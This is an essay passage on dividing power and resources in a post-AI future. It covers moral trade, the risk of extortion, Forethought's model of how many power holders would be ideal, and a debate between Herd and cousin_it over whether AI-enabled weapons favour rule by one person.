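Herd and MacAskill disagree less than it seems from their numbers. MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 5–10% of what it could be. A future that achieved 5% of its potential could still be wonderful for everyone in it, and Herd would count it as good. Herd accepts that losing the other 95% might be a moral tragedy, but thinks such a future would still be an enormous success compared with the alternatives. That other 95% is most of what is at stake for someone deciding whether to defer the choice about space.

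### Trade between people who never agree

The people who hold power might be able to trade even if they never agree. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is a better place, or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, someone who cares about litter could agree to recycle if someone who cares about recycling stops littering.

The same idea could protect beings that the most powerful people don't care about. Suppose one person controls 95% of all resources, runs enormous numbers of digital minds, and doesn't care how they feel. Treating them well would take 1% of all resources. Someone who controls the other 5% does care about digital minds, and offers 2% in exchange for treating them well. Both people gain by their own standards, and the digital minds get better lives even though the more powerful person has learned nothing.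 This trade would be impossible if the indifferent person controlled everything, because nobody else would have anything to offer.

The gains could be largest when dividing space, because different groups want different parts of it. People with ordinary tastes might want the Milky Way and care little about other galaxies. A small minority with vast ambitions could take the distant galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Some resources can also serve two aims at once, as in a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

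Trade works less well when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both think worship matters most but believe in different gods. Either could probably strike a better bargain with an environmentalist.

Threats could undo these gains. The person with 95% could threaten to torture the digital minds unless the other person handed over everything, and would have learned from the first bargain how much the other would give up. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried one out. Trade therefore needs a way to prevent extortion as well as enforce promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied extortion closely, despite its importance.

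### How many holders of power would be best

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to estimate what the world gains when more people hold power. It sorts them into three types. "Bodhisattvas", named after Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, have the correct values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched. "Easygoers" are satisfied with a pleasant Milky Way. In an auction of space, easygoers bid for nearby stars and the other two types share the rest, so the fraction of possible value that the future achieves is

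B / (R + B),

where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals. If there are none of either, the value is about zero. A single bodhisattva among thousands of easygoers could therefore secure nearly everything.

Suppose that a randomly chosen person has a chance p of being a bodhisattva and a chance q of being a rival. With N holders of power, the expected value is

p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

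The model can also include "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value to zero. The table uses Forethought's example, in which p and q are both 1 in 10,000, and adds destroyers at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Holders of power | No destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | about 0% |

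One ruler does terribly here because the model's standard for success is much higher than Herd's. An easygoing ruler who gave everyone a happy life and ignored the other galaxies would be a success for Herd but would score almost nothing in the table. The rates are also guesses. Forethought's rough range for bodhisattvas is from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million. If Herd is right that most people become wise when they can reflect in safety, the true rate is near the top of that range, and a few holders of power would be enough. With p and q both at 1 in 4, one ruler achieves 25% on average and ten achieve almost 50%.

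People who share power can behave better than a sole ruler would, even if none of them is selfless or grows wiser. Suppose each person values a unit of resources spent on some widely shared good, such as preventing suffering, 1% as much as a unit spent on their own projects. A sole ruler with these values would spend everything on their own projects. But if 200 such people each contribute one unit to the shared good, each gives up 1 and gets 200 × 0.01 = 2 in return, so all of them would sign an agreement to contribute. In general, if each person values the shared good at a fraction m of their own projects, such an agreement benefits everyone when there are more than 1/m people.

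Equals can also improve each other's thinking. A dictator's friends have reason to agree because they depend on the dictator, while someone with independent power can disagree more safely. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one person holding power to between ten and a hundred, provided they spend time together and don't retreat to their own flatterers and AI systems.

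Forethought's best estimate from modelling these effects together is that between 10,000 and a million holders would be ideal. The estimate leaves out selection effects and the unfairness of concentrated power, which are both reasons to share power more widely. It also assumes that the holders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. Ten thousand employees of one AI company who seized power together would probably be much more alike, and might count as only a few hundred independent people or fewer.

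Herd prefers a single ruler mainly out of fear of something close to the destroyers. Herd thinks that if billions of people had AI that could invent new weapons, the most vicious of them would eventually use it. cousin_it expects defences to improve just as fast, because larger powers would have better AI. Herd answers that this would have to be true of every kind of weapon. If there were ten kinds and a 95% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of being safe from all ten would be only 60%.

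But 10,000 people are about one in 800,000 of the world's population, so someone could accept Herd's warning about giving such AI to everyone and still reject rule by one person. Herd also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than a single ruler, since averaging its members' wishes would dilute the wishes of any truly horrible member, and safer still if the public directed it. But the members would have to keep cooperating. If they became rivals again, cousin_it expects the winners to be those who spent least on helping anyone else.
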